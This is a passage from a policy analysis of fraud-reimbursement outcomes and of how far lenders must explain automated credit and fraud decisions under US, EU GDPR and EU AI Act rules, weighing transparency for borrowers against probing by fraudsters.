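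Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers stop being careful when somebody else pays, which is an old objection to reimbursement. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, and firms rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. The rejection rate is weak evidence, because firms said the caution rule was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. Some firms also suspected a rise in false claims by customers, but confirmed cases made up only 0.5% of claims by value.

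The regulator's own figures, in PSR (2026), show that firms reimbursed 88% of the money lost, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. This is higher than Frontier Economics' 65% mostly because the regulator leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. A roadmap from PSR (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

### Why a refusal needs a reason

Customers need to know why they were refused so they can challenge the decision, but the same explanation helps a fraudster choose what to falsify next. Suppose a lender relies on 12 fields that an applicant can falsify, and one of them caused the refusal. An attacker who changes one field at a time would need 6.5 attempts on average to find the right one, but only one attempt if the refusal notice correctly names the field.

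American law mostly favors the customer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. But under the regulation's official commentary, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The notice can name "length of residence" without saying how many years would have been enough, so an attacker learns what to change but not by how much.

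The duty to give reasons covers credit decisions but doesn't usually apply when an issuer declines a single card payment at a shop. A traveller whose card is declined abroad may therefore get no explanation, even though a fraud model made the decision, just as a credit model decides on a loan.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may make them if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the decision. According to the regulation's preamble, EU or national law may authorise such decisions for fraud prevention.

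The EU's Court of Justice has read these rights broadly. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it ruled that people are entitled to an understandable account of how a system used their data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

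Such an explanation is very useful to an honest borrower, but it is also close to what an attacker hopes to learn by querying a model. But under the court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would expose its secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the borrower's interest in an explanation.

### The EU AI Act asks for explanations and resistance to attack

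The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist outsiders who try to change their results through methods such as poisoning training data or designing inputs to make a model err. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. A lender using such a system therefore has to explain its decisions while keeping the system hard to fool.

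Which financial systems count as high-risk depends on their purpose. The Irish law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* summarises draft guidelines from May 2026, and the European Commission gives examples:

| Purpose of the system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring people's credit for loans or mortgages | Yes |
| Mainly detecting financial fraud | No |
| Flagging possible fraud in applications for public benefits | Yes |
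| Assessing risk for life or health insurance, even if it also helps detect fraud | Yes |
| Telling loan applicants how their answers may affect approval, separately from the scoring | No |

The exception for fraud detection applies only to systems whose main intended purpose is detecting fraud, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and it doesn't cover checks for money laundering. Those checks often fall outside the high-risk category anyway, because they don't usually assess anyone's creditworthiness.

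The Act lists credit scoring because it can determine access to housing, electricity and phone services and can repeat past discrimination, according to the Act's preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The same reasoning applies to some fraud systems, because a false fraud listing can do similar harm. Yet the customer may have no protection under Articles 15 or 86 from the system that raised the suspicion.

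The tool in the last row of the table, which tells applicants how each answer affects their chances, could help an honest borrower avoid a hopeless application. It could also give an attacker graded feedback without the risk of a refused application. Because the tool is not high-risk, Article 15 doesn't require its provider to guard against this misuse, so the lender has to consider it when protecting the scoring model.

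Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed the rules, including Article 15, for credit scoring and similar uses until 2 December 2027. A system on the market before then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This could discourage a lender from redesigning an old model to withstand a new attack, since the redesign might bring the model under the Act.

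Article 86 has no start date of its own, so it applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which the amendment left in place for such provisions (Future of Privacy Forum [FPF], 2026). But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a refused borrower may have trouble using the Article 86 right before then.

### How much should a bank reveal?

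Cryptographers have long argued that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. If a defence works only while nobody understands it, a leak or a dismissed employee can ruin it. Openness also lets outsiders find errors. It helps honest customers too, because a customer with one refused loan has no way to experiment to discover a secret rule, while a gang can learn the rule by probing the system and then share it.

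Unlike an encryption system, a fraud rule often has no secret key to protect it once the rule is public. If a bank announces that it checks gift-card purchases above \$150, a thief can spend \$149. If the limit is secret, the thief has to search for it, and when every failed attempt uses up a stolen card, the search may cost more than the fraud is worth. Even a secret that lasts only a few weeks can give the bank time to retrain its model. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a website that lets anyone try thousands of inputs for free.

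How much a company should explain a decision depends on what the explanation would let someone do. A lender can safely tell an applicant that a credit bureau reports a missed payment, because the applicant can dispute the record but can't edit it. Revealing the minimum income for a loan is riskier if the lender doesn't check the income applicants report. If the lender confirms income with employers, it can publish the minimum, and people who earn too little will know not to apply.

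If explaining a decision would expose a weakness the bank can't yet fix, the bank can ask for more proof of identity before giving the details. An honest customer has to do this only once, while a gang that wants 50 explanations needs 50 identities that pass the check. At \$42 per account, the gang would spend \$2,100 before stealing anything. The check also inconveniences honest customers, so the bank should use it only when the explanation is worth that much to an attacker.
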